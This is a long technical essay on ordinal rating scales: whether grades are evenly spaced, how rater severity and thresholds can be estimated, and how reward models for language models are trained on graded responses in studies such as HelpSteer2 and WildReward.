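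Statistical significance is more fragile. Of the discussed estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85 per cent can lose significance under a plausible spacing. But of those with an original p-value below 0.001, 95 per cent stay significant at the 5 per cent level under any spacing.

The relative sizes of effects are the least secure findings. Using answers from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. If the steps between grades are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. Plausible spacings give figures from $186,000 to $312,000, but none reverses the sign of the unemployment or income effect. Across nine published studies, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect ranges from 2 to 5.

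The same problem affects measures other than happiness. In 16 papers from the five leading economics journals, Kaiser and Lepinteur could reverse the sign of between 44 and 58 per cent of coefficients for risk aversion, trust, political preferences and other attitudes if they allowed any spacing between the grades. The figure for wellbeing in the same journals was 41 per cent.

### The scale behind the scale

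The most serious objection to the slider experiment is that the line is itself a scale. A participant who spaces the sliders evenly has shown that the answers feel evenly spread along the line, but the step from 8 to 9 might still represent a much larger change in satisfaction than the step from 3 to 4, and the participant might have no way of noticing. Participants may also choose equal gaps because these are the easiest to justify to a researcher.

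The other methods avoid this problem only by relying on another assumption. Height and weight give an outside standard, but applying the result to satisfaction assumes that people use a scale in the same way for everything. The difference between height and weight in the 2026 survey gives some reason to doubt that. The experiment with instructions has the advantage of not asking anyone to describe a scale. But if people cannot tell what equal steps in satisfaction would be, the instruction will change little, and the result will look like even spacing.

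Plant adds evidence from a study by Krueger and Schkade, who asked people about their feelings twice, two weeks apart. The answers changed by similar amounts whether people were generally happy or unhappy. If the top steps of the scale covered far more happiness than the lower ones, happy people's answers should have changed less. This inference holds only if real moods vary equally at every level of happiness. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite earlier work by Kaiser and Oswald, in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health had a nearly straight-line relationship with whether they later left them. This behavioural evidence supports even spacing only if the chance of leaving falls steadily as actual satisfaction rises.

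These assumptions differ enough that at least one of the methods would probably have revealed a severe distortion. Bond and Lang showed how easily a change of scale can reverse a comparison of average happiness, but Plant is right that they offered no evidence that people use such strongly distorted scales. All the methods could still share a moderate distortion, which could matter for close rankings and for trade-offs.

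### Whether there is a stable merit to report

Most people have some settled view of how their life is going, but a rater may have no such view of a chatbot's answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the judgments used to train language models often don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot.

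Ghafouri and colleagues use two datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference in these cases was 35 points. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these 44 cases to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences that people constructed as they answered, four to confusion or carelessness, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. They acknowledge that this classification is interpretive, that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that nobody can observe what the raters were thinking. A rater who saw the greeting next to a better reply on one occasion and a worse one on another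 could have had a real preference each time. They also selected cases with large differences, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such instability is.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often a rater scores equivalent prompts differently. Its raters scored prompts for harmfulness, and Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs they considered equivalent. In 281 cases where the same rater scored both prompts in a pair, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, three pairs are very few, and "equivalent" is again a judgment. In one pair, one prompt is about which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and the other is about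 where its chief executive went to college, which are different questions even if both are harmless.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is a bias and not just noise. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has no room to be inconsistent.

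Merit may still have a numerical scale when scores are unstable, since the threshold model allows for noise, and an average over many raters can still be informative. But if a rater has no view of how good a greeting is, neither even nor uneven spacing describes that rater's grades. Raters are most likely to lack a view on trivial content, where developers lose little by dropping the grades. For contested content, a change of wording or context may change how good a rater thinks a response is, as well as where it falls relative to the thresholds.

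### From numbers to words

The closest evidence on verbal labels comes from two studies that Plant describes. In 1991 van Praag asked people to place six labels, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they generally spaced them roughly equally. In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked people to score adjectives such as "bad", "average" and "fantastic" from 0 to 10, and their answers broadly overlapped. The YouGov results are stronger evidence that people agree on what the words mean than that the words are evenly spaced.

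Neither study was about the quality of text, and both let people use the labels in their everyday sense. Raters of chatbot responses often have written instructions. If the instructions reserve "good" for answers without any errors, they can create a large step between grades that a survey of ordinary usage would not reveal. A company could check this cheaply by having its raters do the slider task with its own labels, although the objection about the line would still apply.

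It is also unclear how the figures for eleven numbers apply to three words. If each word covers several points of a finer scale, irregular gaps within its range partly cancel. An unevenness of up to 0.2 may then be a reasonable guess for words too, which would put "fair" between 0.4 and 0.6. But if each word has its own irregular position, the two steps might differ from their average by half that average, as the gaps between the numbers typically do, and "fair" could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

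Neither range shows whether response A or B is better, because that depends on whether fair is above or below 0.5. But both ranges narrow the trade-off between citations and length in the earlier example, where one citation made up for 100 to 400 extra words. The narrower range for fair reduces this to about 175 to 230 words, and the wider one to about 140 to 280.

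## Recovering the scores of individual raters

When raters use different thresholds, their grades can make the better candidate look worse. *Grading in Groups* (Michael Morreau, 2016) describes two job applicants, Jack and Jill, who have each taken two tests. Mr Easy, who graded one test, gives a B for scores as low as 60 per cent. Ms Measly, who graded the other, requires at least 85 per cent for a B and can give a D for 65 per cent.

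| | Mr Easy's test | Ms Measly's test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D | 76.5% |

An employer who sees only the grades will choose Jack, although Jill has the higher average. Easy gives a B for both 63 and 89 per cent, so Jill's 26-point lead on his test does not show in the grades. Jack leads by 24 points on Measly's test, and there his grade is two higher than Jill's.

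Morreau calls a rule for ranking items by their grades *sound* if its rankings are guaranteed to match the graders' underlying view of the items' merit. Sound rules can exist when we know that all graders have the same thresholds, but he proves that when we know nothing about the thresholds, no rule can be sound and also satisfy the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. These conditions include ranking one item above another whenever every grader gives it a higher grade, and not just copying one grader. Arrow's theorem, which is about combining people's rankings, is relevant because grades from someone whose thresholds could be anywhere show only how that person ranks the items.

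Most panels fall between these extremes. We can often learn something about thresholds by having raters grade the same items. A rule for recovering individual scores may also be right most of the time, even if it can fail.

### Severity, thresholds and noise

Suppose that rater j gives item i the score

$$x_{ij}=a_j+b_jm_i+s_j\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where m is merit and ε is noise in standard units. The number a_j sets the general level of the rater's scores, b_j is how strongly they respond to merit, and s_j is the amount of noise. The rater then converts the score into a grade using personal thresholds τ_j1, τ_j2 and so on. The probability of a grade no higher than k is

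$$F\!\left(\frac{\tau_{jk}-a_j-b_jm_i}{s_j}\right).$$

We can change one rater's private scale without affecting any of these probabilities. For any c and any positive d, replace

$$a_j\to c+d\,a_j,\quad b_j\to d\,b_j,\quad s_j\to d\,s_j,\quad \tau_{jk}\to c+d\,\tau_{jk}.$$

We can also change the scale of merit for everyone. For any u and any positive v, replace

$$m_i\to\frac{m_i-u}{v},\quad b_j\to v\,b_j,\quad a_j\to a_j+u\,b_j.$$

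Each rater has a separate c and d, so with J raters, 2J + 2 numbers must be set by convention. Merkle and colleagues need the same number of constraints for an ordinal factor model with one underlying quality, where survey questions take the place of raters.

This limits what "severe" can mean. One rater may think less of every response than a colleague does. Another may think just as well of them but demand more for each grade. If the differences are of the same size, the two give every grade equally often, and no amount of grading will distinguish them. The data can reveal at most

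$$t_{jk}=\frac{\tau_{jk}-a_j}{b_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s_j}{b_j}.$$

If the noise is symmetric, t_jk is the level of merit at which rater j has an even chance of giving a grade above k. The ratio s_j/b_j is the rater's noise in units of merit. From here on, a rater's thresholds are the values t_jk, and a severe rater is one with high thresholds.

How much we can learn about them depends on who graded what and on what we assume.

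| Assumptions | What exact grade frequencies determine |
|---|---|
| All raters share their thresholds, and the noise has a known shape | The items' merits, apart from the zero and the unit |
| Thresholds and noise differ freely, at least three raters grade the same items, their errors are independent, and merit and noise are normal | Each rater's thresholds and noise, measured in spreads of merit from the average item |
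| Raters have no items in common, and we know nothing about how the items differ | How a rater's own items compare, but not whether a gap between raters comes from severity or merit |

### Linking raters through shared items

Linking is easiest to understand when the scores are visible. The basic model in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024) treats a score as the sum of the item's merit, a constant for the rater, and noise. We leave out the noise for now and consider two raters who score five responses.

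| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 60 | 70 | 50 | | |
| Rater 2 | | | 65 | 80 | 75 |

Without R, rater 1's average is 65 and rater 2's is 77.5. Rater 2 may be more lenient, may have scored better responses, or both, and we can't tell which from these scores alone. But both raters scored R, and rater 2 gave it 15 points more. Subtracting 15 points from rater 2's scores puts S at 65 and T at 60, so Q is the best of the five responses.

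The link can also be indirect. If rater 2 shares an item with rater 3, we can compare rater 3 with rater 1 too.

When scores are noisy, a single shared item links the two groups of responses imprecisely. If each score has a random error of 10 points, the difference between two scores for R has a standard error of 14 points. That error affects every comparison between the groups, and having each rater score more unshared responses would not reduce it. With 25 shared items, the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

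If raters give grades, they need to share still more items. When both grade R fair, we learn only that R is probably between each rater's lower and upper thresholds for that grade. A constant shift is also the simplest difference between two raters. If one uses a more stretched scale, we need shared items at different levels of merit. To locate a particular threshold precisely, we need some items close to it.

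Studies link raters in different ways. In an examination of dental students in Tokyo, two of the five raters assessed all 30 students, and the other three each assessed a separate group of ten. Those three can be compared only through the two who assessed everyone. In a study of smells, each participant rated ten odours, and every set of ten contained the same two.

Random assignment can replace shared items. If a company gives each rater a large random sample of responses, the samples have nearly the same average merit, so a rater who gives lower grades is probably more severe. A statistical model can also assume similar average merit when nobody randomised the assignment, and it will then estimate every rater's severity even if the raters share no items.

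Raters can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, examines 431 stories that the same three people graded for coherence from 1 to 5. One rater gave 62 per cent of the stories a 5, and another gave 41 per cent a 1. Since they all read the same stories, the difference must come from the raters.

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between experts that are harder to interpret. Experts scored 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. Average scores varied substantially from one expert to another, especially for users' need and market size. However, experts judged only patents they could confidently interpret, and they scored need and market size only for ideas they had found specific enough.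 Some experts may therefore have seen better ideas than others.

The experts often agreed on exact scores no more than they would by chance. Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts still had a good deal in common, because their lists of above-median ideas overlapped more. But on the paper's overlap scale, two halves of a list, each picked independently at random, would score about a third. Some of the reported figures, such as 0.33 and 0.42, are at or not much above that.

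There is better evidence that individual experts are consistent. Language models usually predicted an expert's scores more accurately when given that expert's past scores than when given other experts' scores. For example, one expert gave an idea for customising medical record systems 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A model given this expert's past scores also predicted 2, while one given other experts' scores predicted 4. The two models described the idea similarly and differed mainly in how much novelty they required.

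### When every rater has different thresholds

If raters differ in consistency as well as in their thresholds, two raters per item are not enough. Suppose that merit and noise are normal and that the raters' errors are independent. The grades then determine the correlation between two raters' underlying scores, but not the units of either. Let λ_j be the correlation between rater j's scores and merit. The correlation between raters 1 and 2 is

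$$r_{12}=\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If r₁₂ is 0.72, λ₁ and λ₂ could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.8 and 0.9, or many other pairs. We could assume that the two raters are equally consistent, which makes both values 0.85, or we could add a third rater. If r₁₃ is 0.63 and r₂₃ is 0.56, then

$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}=\frac{0.72\times0.63}{0.56}=0.81.$$

This gives λ₁ = 0.9, λ₂ = 0.8 and λ₃ = 0.7, which can be used to calculate the thresholds. Suppose rater 1 grades 40 per cent of the items good and rater 2 only 20 per cent. Rater 1's upper threshold is 0.253 spreads above the average of that rater's own scores. On the merit scale, it is 0.253/0.9, or 0.28, spreads above the average item. By the same calculation, rater 2's upper threshold is 0.842/0.8, or 1.05, spreads above the average item.

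"Merit" in this calculation is whatever the three raters' scores have in common. If all three overrate long answers, length will count as part of merit.

Statisticians call this an ordinal factor model. Merkle and colleagues set the units by giving every survey question the same outer thresholds. Doing the same with raters would not make them equally severe, because the differences in severity would appear in a_j and b_j instead. Merkle and colleagues also show that if every question responds equally to the underlying quality and has thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and so on, the model's estimates are almost the same as those from the usual practice of averaging whole-number codes, except when answers are extreme.

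They test the spacing with data from 392 people who answered seven questions about science on a four-grade scale of agreement. With the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 3.5, even spacing would put the middle threshold at 2.5. Estimates of the middle threshold ranged from 2.12 to 2.52, so two of the questions came close to even spacing and others did not. But the model fitted these data badly, so the exact figures are not reliable.

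### Many-facet Rasch models

Examiners often use a model that Linacre introduced in 1989, the *many-facet Rasch model*. In its simplest form, the log odds of grade k against the grade below are

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=m_i-c_j-d_k,$$

where c_j is the rater's severity and d_k is the difficulty of reaching grade k. Raters may differ in severity, but they all have the same spacing and are equally consistent.

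These restrictions make it easy to compare raters. Suppose there are only two grades, accept and reject, and raters 1 and 2 disagree about an item. The odds that rater 1 is the one who accepted it are

$$\frac{P(\text{1 accepts, 2 rejects})}{P(\text{1 rejects, 2 accepts})}=e^{c_2-c_1}.$$

The item's merit cancels out. If rater 1 accepts in three out of four disagreements, the odds are 3 and rater 2 is more severe by log 3, or about 1.1, whether the items are good or bad. This does not work if one rater is noisier than the other.

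Later versions let raters differ in consistency and in the difficulty of each step. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds two effects of the order in which a rater sees the items. A rater can become stricter or more lenient after a good item, by an amount that depends on how good it was. Raters can also get better or worse at telling items apart as they go. The model also includes each rater's bias for or against each item, which it can separate from noise because raters answer several questions about every item.

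Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to the dental examination and to 100 participants from the study of smells. An index of the participants' ability to distinguish odours rose from 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth. The evidence that raters compare each item with the previous one is much weaker, because every dental examiner's estimate and even the largest estimates for smells were compatible with no effect. Mignemi and colleagues also guessed the order of the dental students from their positions in the data file.

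Personal biases and question-specific effects mattered far more than the two order effects. In the study of smells, adding them improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by about 1,500 points, and adding the order effects improved it by another 14.

Correcting for raters doesn't always change much. In both applications, the rank correlation between the model's estimates and plain averages was about 0.9. In one simulation with order effects and two distinct groups of people being graded, the model's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.87 for the averages. There is less to correct when most raters see most items.

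### Raters who differ only in their thresholds

So far, raters have disagreed partly because their scores are noisy. Suppose instead that they all see an item's merit exactly, and differ only in the merit they require for a grade of fair. Let H(t) be the share of raters whose threshold for fair is t or lower. A rater gives at least fair when the item's merit reaches that threshold, so

$$\text{share giving at least fair}=H(m_i),\qquad m_i=H^{-1}(\text{share}).$$

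We can therefore recover merit from the share if we know H. Response A was graded at least "fair" by 80 per cent of raters, B by 70 per cent and C by 90 per cent. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the merits of A, B and C are 80, 70 and 90, and C leads A by as much as A leads B. If the thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the merits are about 67, 60 and 76, and C's lead over A is about 1.4 times A's lead over B. If we don't know H, we can recover only the order of the merits from the shares.

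This is the same problem as not knowing the shape of the noise. A score m + ε passes a fixed threshold τ exactly when m passes τ − ε, so the percentages passing a single threshold are the same whether we put the variation in the scores or in the threshold.

We can test the idea that raters differ only in their thresholds. If they all agree on merit, no rater can give a better response a lower grade than a worse one. More raters gave at least fair to A than to B, so A would have to be better, and everyone who graded B good would have graded A good too. But 40 per cent graded B good and only 30 per cent graded A good. If one panel graded both responses, some of its members must have disagreed about the merit of the responses.

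Varied thresholds can even be useful. A hundred accurate raters who share the same two thresholds can sort items into only three groups, but if all 200 thresholds differ, the panel can distinguish up to 201 levels of merit. In *Supergrading*, Morreau develops a way of ranking items that uses these differences. Training raters to use identical thresholds would remove this benefit, though it would make the grades fairer when raters see different items.

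### Anchors from outside the panel

Shared items link raters to one another, but researchers can sometimes also check raters' answers against external evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the examples of comparing people's reports of voting with public records and their assessments of their health with medical tests.

Where nothing like this exists, *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) suggests *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of hypothetical people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In one comparison, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed when King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes.

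The same method works for graded responses. Suppose two raters grade a weak sample response V, a stronger one W, and a new response.

| | V | W | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Rater 2 | Poor | Fair | Fair |

Both raters grade the new response fair, which is the grade rater 1 gave V and rater 2 gave W. The analyst can replace each grade with a position: below V, level with V, between V and W, level with W, or above W. These positions are comparable across raters but still only ordinal, and "level" means only that the rater gave both responses the same grade. If a rater also gives V and W the same grade, the new response's position is even less certain.

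The method needs two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the same thresholds when they grade the vignettes as when they grade the actual items. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees any given vignette as having the same level of the quality, apart from random error.

Equivalence can be partly checked by seeing whether raters put the vignettes in the same order. If many raters prefer V to W, they are not all judging the same quality in the same way. Passing this check proves little, since raters can agree on the order and still see the distances between vignettes differently. Checking consistency usually requires an outside measure, and when a good one exists there is less need for vignettes. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers further methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

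For raters of chatbots, consistency is the easier assumption to defend. A company can mix the same sample responses into everyone's work without marking them, so raters have no reason to treat them differently. Equivalence is more doubtful. If rater 2 really thinks V is a bad answer, the method will treat this opinion as a high threshold and wrongly adjust all of rater 2's other grades upwards.

Surveys often collect too few vignette ratings to estimate each person's thresholds. Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, asked 3,012 adults in six countries to rate their own health but had vignette ratings from only 406 of them. These data can help correct comparisons between countries or age groups, but they provide no individual thresholds for the other 2,606 people.

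Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, instead use *calibration questions*, designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, to estimate how much each person shifts and stretches the scale. Suppose a survey shows lines covering 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the screen and asks people to rate their length from 0 to 100. One person answers 35, 50 and 65, and another answers 30, 60 and 90. Both later rate their life satisfaction at 60. The first person's answers fit 25 + 0.5m, where m is the percentage of the screen the line covers, so their 60 corresponds to 70 on the common scale. The second person's answers fit 10 + m, so their 60 corresponds to 50.

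Two lines would be enough to calculate the shift and the stretch, and the third makes it possible to test whether the relationship is linear. Adding more lines cannot show that people rate satisfaction the way they rate length. Benjamin and colleagues therefore separate scale use common to all questions from scale use specific to one aspect of wellbeing. Among about 3,350 people recruited online, they found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences can change the results of comparisons between groups.

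### Anchors that share the raters' errors

An anchor can also have errors. Suppose a company checks its raters against reference scores from experts, and both groups overrate long answers. Their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are. Sunkavalli asks when we can estimate the correlation between an anchor's errors and the errors shared by a panel of language models acting as raters.

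If the raters and the anchors all use ordinal grades, the data do not determine this correlation, however many anchors there are. Sunkavalli gives an example in which correlations of 0.30 and 0.80 fit the data equally well. Each new ordinal anchor adds some information but also another unknown unit, so the uncertainty remains. Even knowing that one anchor is free of shared errors does not determine the correlation for another.

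Anchors scored on a continuous scale have a visible unit, and three of them are enough if the raters' shared errors come from a single source. In simulations with six raters, five grades and 4,000 items, the true correlations for three anchors were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and the average estimates were 0.28, 0.67 and 0.48. Estimates were worse with smaller samples. With three simulated raters based on the people who graded the 431 stories, the average estimate for an anchor with no shared errors was 0.37, which would wrongly suggest that it had some.

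Sunkavalli also provides a test of whether the model suits a particular panel. Both real panels he tried, one of people and one of six language models, failed it. The remedy requires real raters to fit the model, so it is less well supported than the negative result, which holds even in a model this simple.

### The score behind a single grade

Even if we know a rater's thresholds exactly, a grade only places the score in an interval. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a grade of fair means a score between 0 and 1, and a grade of good means any score above 1.

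A fitted model can add an expected value. If scores are normal with mean m and spread s, the average of those above 1 is

$$m+s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{1-m}{s},$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The distributions fitted earlier to the grades of A and B give the following averages.

| Response | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.41 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| B | −0.82 | 0.51 | 1.92 |

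A rater who grades both responses good therefore has an expected score of 1.46 for A and 1.92 for B, despite giving no sign of preferring B. The score for B is higher because the rest of the panel disagreed more about B, so the model fitted a wider distribution. If a student contested a mark, it would be odd to tell them that the examiner's score was 1.92, because that number comes mostly from other examiners.

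Individual scores also vary widely around these averages. According to the model, 90 per cent of the scores behind a "good" grade for A lie between 1.03 and 2.20. The averages also depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A grade of "good" shows only that the score is above 1, so other distributions with the same percentages of each grade could put the average for "good" anywhere above 1.

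To learn more about one rater's score, we need more answers from that rater. If the rater grades two responses "fair" and prefers one of them, we know which score is higher, though both could be anywhere between the thresholds for "fair". A finer scale narrows this interval, and response times may indicate whether the score is close to a threshold.

Asking several questions about the same item also helps. In the dental examination, raters graded each student on 30 separate points, so Mignemi and colleagues could estimate each rater's overall view of a student. They define this view as the student's ability minus the rater's bias against that student. For the first student on the list, they estimate a correlation of 0.91 between the views of the two most discerning raters. For another student, the correlation between the views of one of these two and the least discerning rater was only 0.50.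 The formula also gives a correlation for raters with no students in common, but Mignemi and colleagues describe it as a prediction of the model.

### Effects that survive differing thresholds

Sometimes we only want to know how a change to the items affects their scores. *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (Goff, 2022) shows that we can learn this even if everyone has different, arbitrarily spaced thresholds. The change must be unrelated to people's thresholds and to everything else that affects their scores, as in a randomised experiment. It must also not change the thresholds. Comparing lottery winners with players who lost meets these conditions, provided that winning doesn't change what people mean by eight out of ten.

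Suppose an experimenter randomly varies the length of a chatbot's responses. A slightly longer response changes a rater's grade only if the score was already next to one of that rater's thresholds. If z is length and the grades are coded as whole numbers, the average grade changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,E[\text{grade}]}{dz}=\sum_k E_j\big[f_j(\tau_{jk})\,e_j(\tau_{jk})\big].$$

Here f_j is the density of rater j's scores at a threshold, e_j is the average effect of length on the scores there, and E_j averages over raters. Densities are never negative, so if extra length raises everyone's scores, the average grade cannot fall, wherever the thresholds are.

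The densities do not add up to 1, so the size of this effect has no fixed unit. If the experimenter also varies how many seconds people wait for the response, the same densities apply to both effects and cancel in their ratio, which shows how much length makes up for an extra second. The ratio is an average over raters whose scores are at a threshold, and other raters may see the trade-off differently. Recoding the grades gives some thresholds more weight, so the ratio can still depend on the coding if the trade-off varies with merit.

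This argument applies only to changes that can be made arbitrarily small, such as changes in length. Adding a warning to a response is all or nothing and can push a score past thresholds that were some distance away, so its effect has different weights from the effect of length. Goff finds that if there are many grades and each person spaces them evenly, an all-or-nothing change can look up to twice as large, relative to a gradual one, as it really is. That limit may not hold for three grades.

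The direction can also mislead when raters react differently. If extra length pleases raters near a threshold and annoys the rest, the average grade can rise while the average score falls. The method also does not rank groups by their average score. An experimenter could use it to test whether cutting a paragraph would improve A, but not whether A has a higher average score than B.

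## Reward models trained on grades of single responses

A reward model usually learns from a handful of grades per response, whereas a panel might give one response a hundred, and it must then score responses that nobody has graded. Developers have to turn each grade into a training target for the network. Some methods assume from the start that the grades are evenly spaced, while others assume it only at the end.

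### Regression on the codes

The simplest target is the code itself. If g is the coded grade of response y to prompt x, training makes the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y)-g\big)^2$$

as small as possible on average. Among responses that look alike to the network, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average code. With unlimited data, the reward would therefore be this average, which depends on the spacing as any average of grades does. The evenly spaced codes 1, 2 and 3 would give A and B the same reward, and a higher code for fair would put A ahead. Training cannot show which coding is better, because the error is itself a distance from the codes.

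*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 21,362 responses for training reward models. Annotators graded each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. For helpfulness, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. The training target for each response is the average of several annotators' grades.

Regression trains reward models on grades and Bradley–Terry training uses comparisons, so it was hard to tell which produced better models. HelpSteer2-Preference made a fair test possible because its annotators both graded and compared the same responses. Preferences worked out from the grades had given poor results in early experiments. Wang and colleagues started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses the higher reward.

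| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, using only the winner | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, counting strong preferences more | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |

The best version of each method did about equally well. With this many tasks, a score near 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point, so a difference of 0.3 means little. Using both kinds of data gave the best result, which rose to 94.1 when Wang and colleagues moved the network's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had taken them. The model that predicted only helpfulness did slightly better than one that also predicted verbosity, although the HelpSteer2 team had argued that predicting verbosity separately helps a model avoid mistaking length for quality.

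These scores are weak evidence for even spacing. RewardBench checks only which of two rewards is higher, so applying any increasing function to a model's rewards would leave its score unchanged. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on unevenly spaced codes, and such a model might have done just as well.

An advantage of regression is that its predictions keep the meaning of the grades. They mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can read a 3 as "mostly helpful" for any prompt. By contrast, the rewards of the model that scored 94.1 ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and Bradley–Terry training makes them comparable only between responses to the same prompt. But although a regression prediction of 3.5 is numerically halfway between "mostly helpful" and "perfectly helpful", the response's helpfulness isn't necessarily halfway between them.

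### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression replaces the code with a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each cut between neighbouring grades. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used it to learn from the reactions of ordinary chatbot users. It took conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort users' follow-up messages by how satisfied the user seemed with the previous response. Dropping neutral messages left about 186,000 responses in four ordered categories: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

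With these categories numbered 1 to 4, the loss for a response in category y is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf 1(y>k)\log P_k+\mathbf 1(y\le k)\log(1-P_k)\Big],$$

where P_k is the network's probability that the reaction is above category k, and the symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each term is smallest on average when P_k equals the true share of reactions above that cut. Ordered logit predicts the same shares from a single score and a set of thresholds. The loss uses only the order of the categories.

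Even spacing returns when Peng and colleagues turn the three probabilities into a reward:

$$R=1+P_1+P_2+P_3.$$

This reward is the expected category number, which counts every step between adjacent categories as 1. With unlimited data, a regression on the codes 1 to 4 would give each response the same reward as this method does. Peng and colleagues say that ordinal regression does not assume uniform intervals, which is true of their loss but not of their reward.

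Two invented responses, F and G, show what depends on this last step.

| Response | Above rejection | Above correction | Above engagement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 50% | 10% | 2.5 |
| G | 70% | 60% | 20% | 2.5 |

More users reject G outright, but more are also very pleased with it. Arguably, the step from correction to engagement should count double, because it separates complaints from approval. F would then get 3.0 and G 3.1. A developer can make this change without retraining the network, which is an advantage over regression on codes. The separate probabilities also show when one response is ahead at every cut, so that the spacing cannot change the order.

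One could instead use the score from an ordered logit as the reward. This avoids assigning numbers to the categories, but the distances between scores then depend on the assumed shape of the noise.

The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, lower than seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial style misleads a reward model, it scored 69.7, higher than the best of the others at 62.8. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used another reward model, ArmoRM. This training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt, so it depended on the order of the rewards and not on their sizes.

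Peng and colleagues also tested whether rewards are comparable across prompts, using 948 responses that had drawn positive or negative reactions. WildReward was better than models trained on pairs at giving the well-received responses higher rewards. But the reactions came from the same source as its training data, and gpt-oss-120b had sorted them in a similar way. That gave WildReward an advantage over models trained for a different purpose.

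A user's reaction can also be a poor guide to a response's quality, since users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Correcting 572 such labels raised the smaller model's accuracy from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent on prompts where refusing is the better response, but lowered it from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent on harmless prompts. Some labels may not reflect users' reactions at all, because the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to rely on its own judgement of the response when a user's message was unclear, marking a good response as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. It is unclear how often it did so.

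### Ratings tied to good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, or OPRM, which gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The network reads the prompt and the response, followed by "Score:", and its probabilities for the nine digits become the distribution. The developers train it on pairs in which people or models preferred one response. If p_c and p_r are the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses, the probability that the chosen one gets the higher rating is

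$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j<i}p_r(j),$$

and the loss is −log P.

This loss, too, depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7. Then P is 0.75. If the 8 becomes a 9, P is still 0.75, but the chosen response's average rating rises from 7 to 7.5. The reward is this average, which assumes that the nine ratings are evenly spaced, and nothing in the training supports that assumption.

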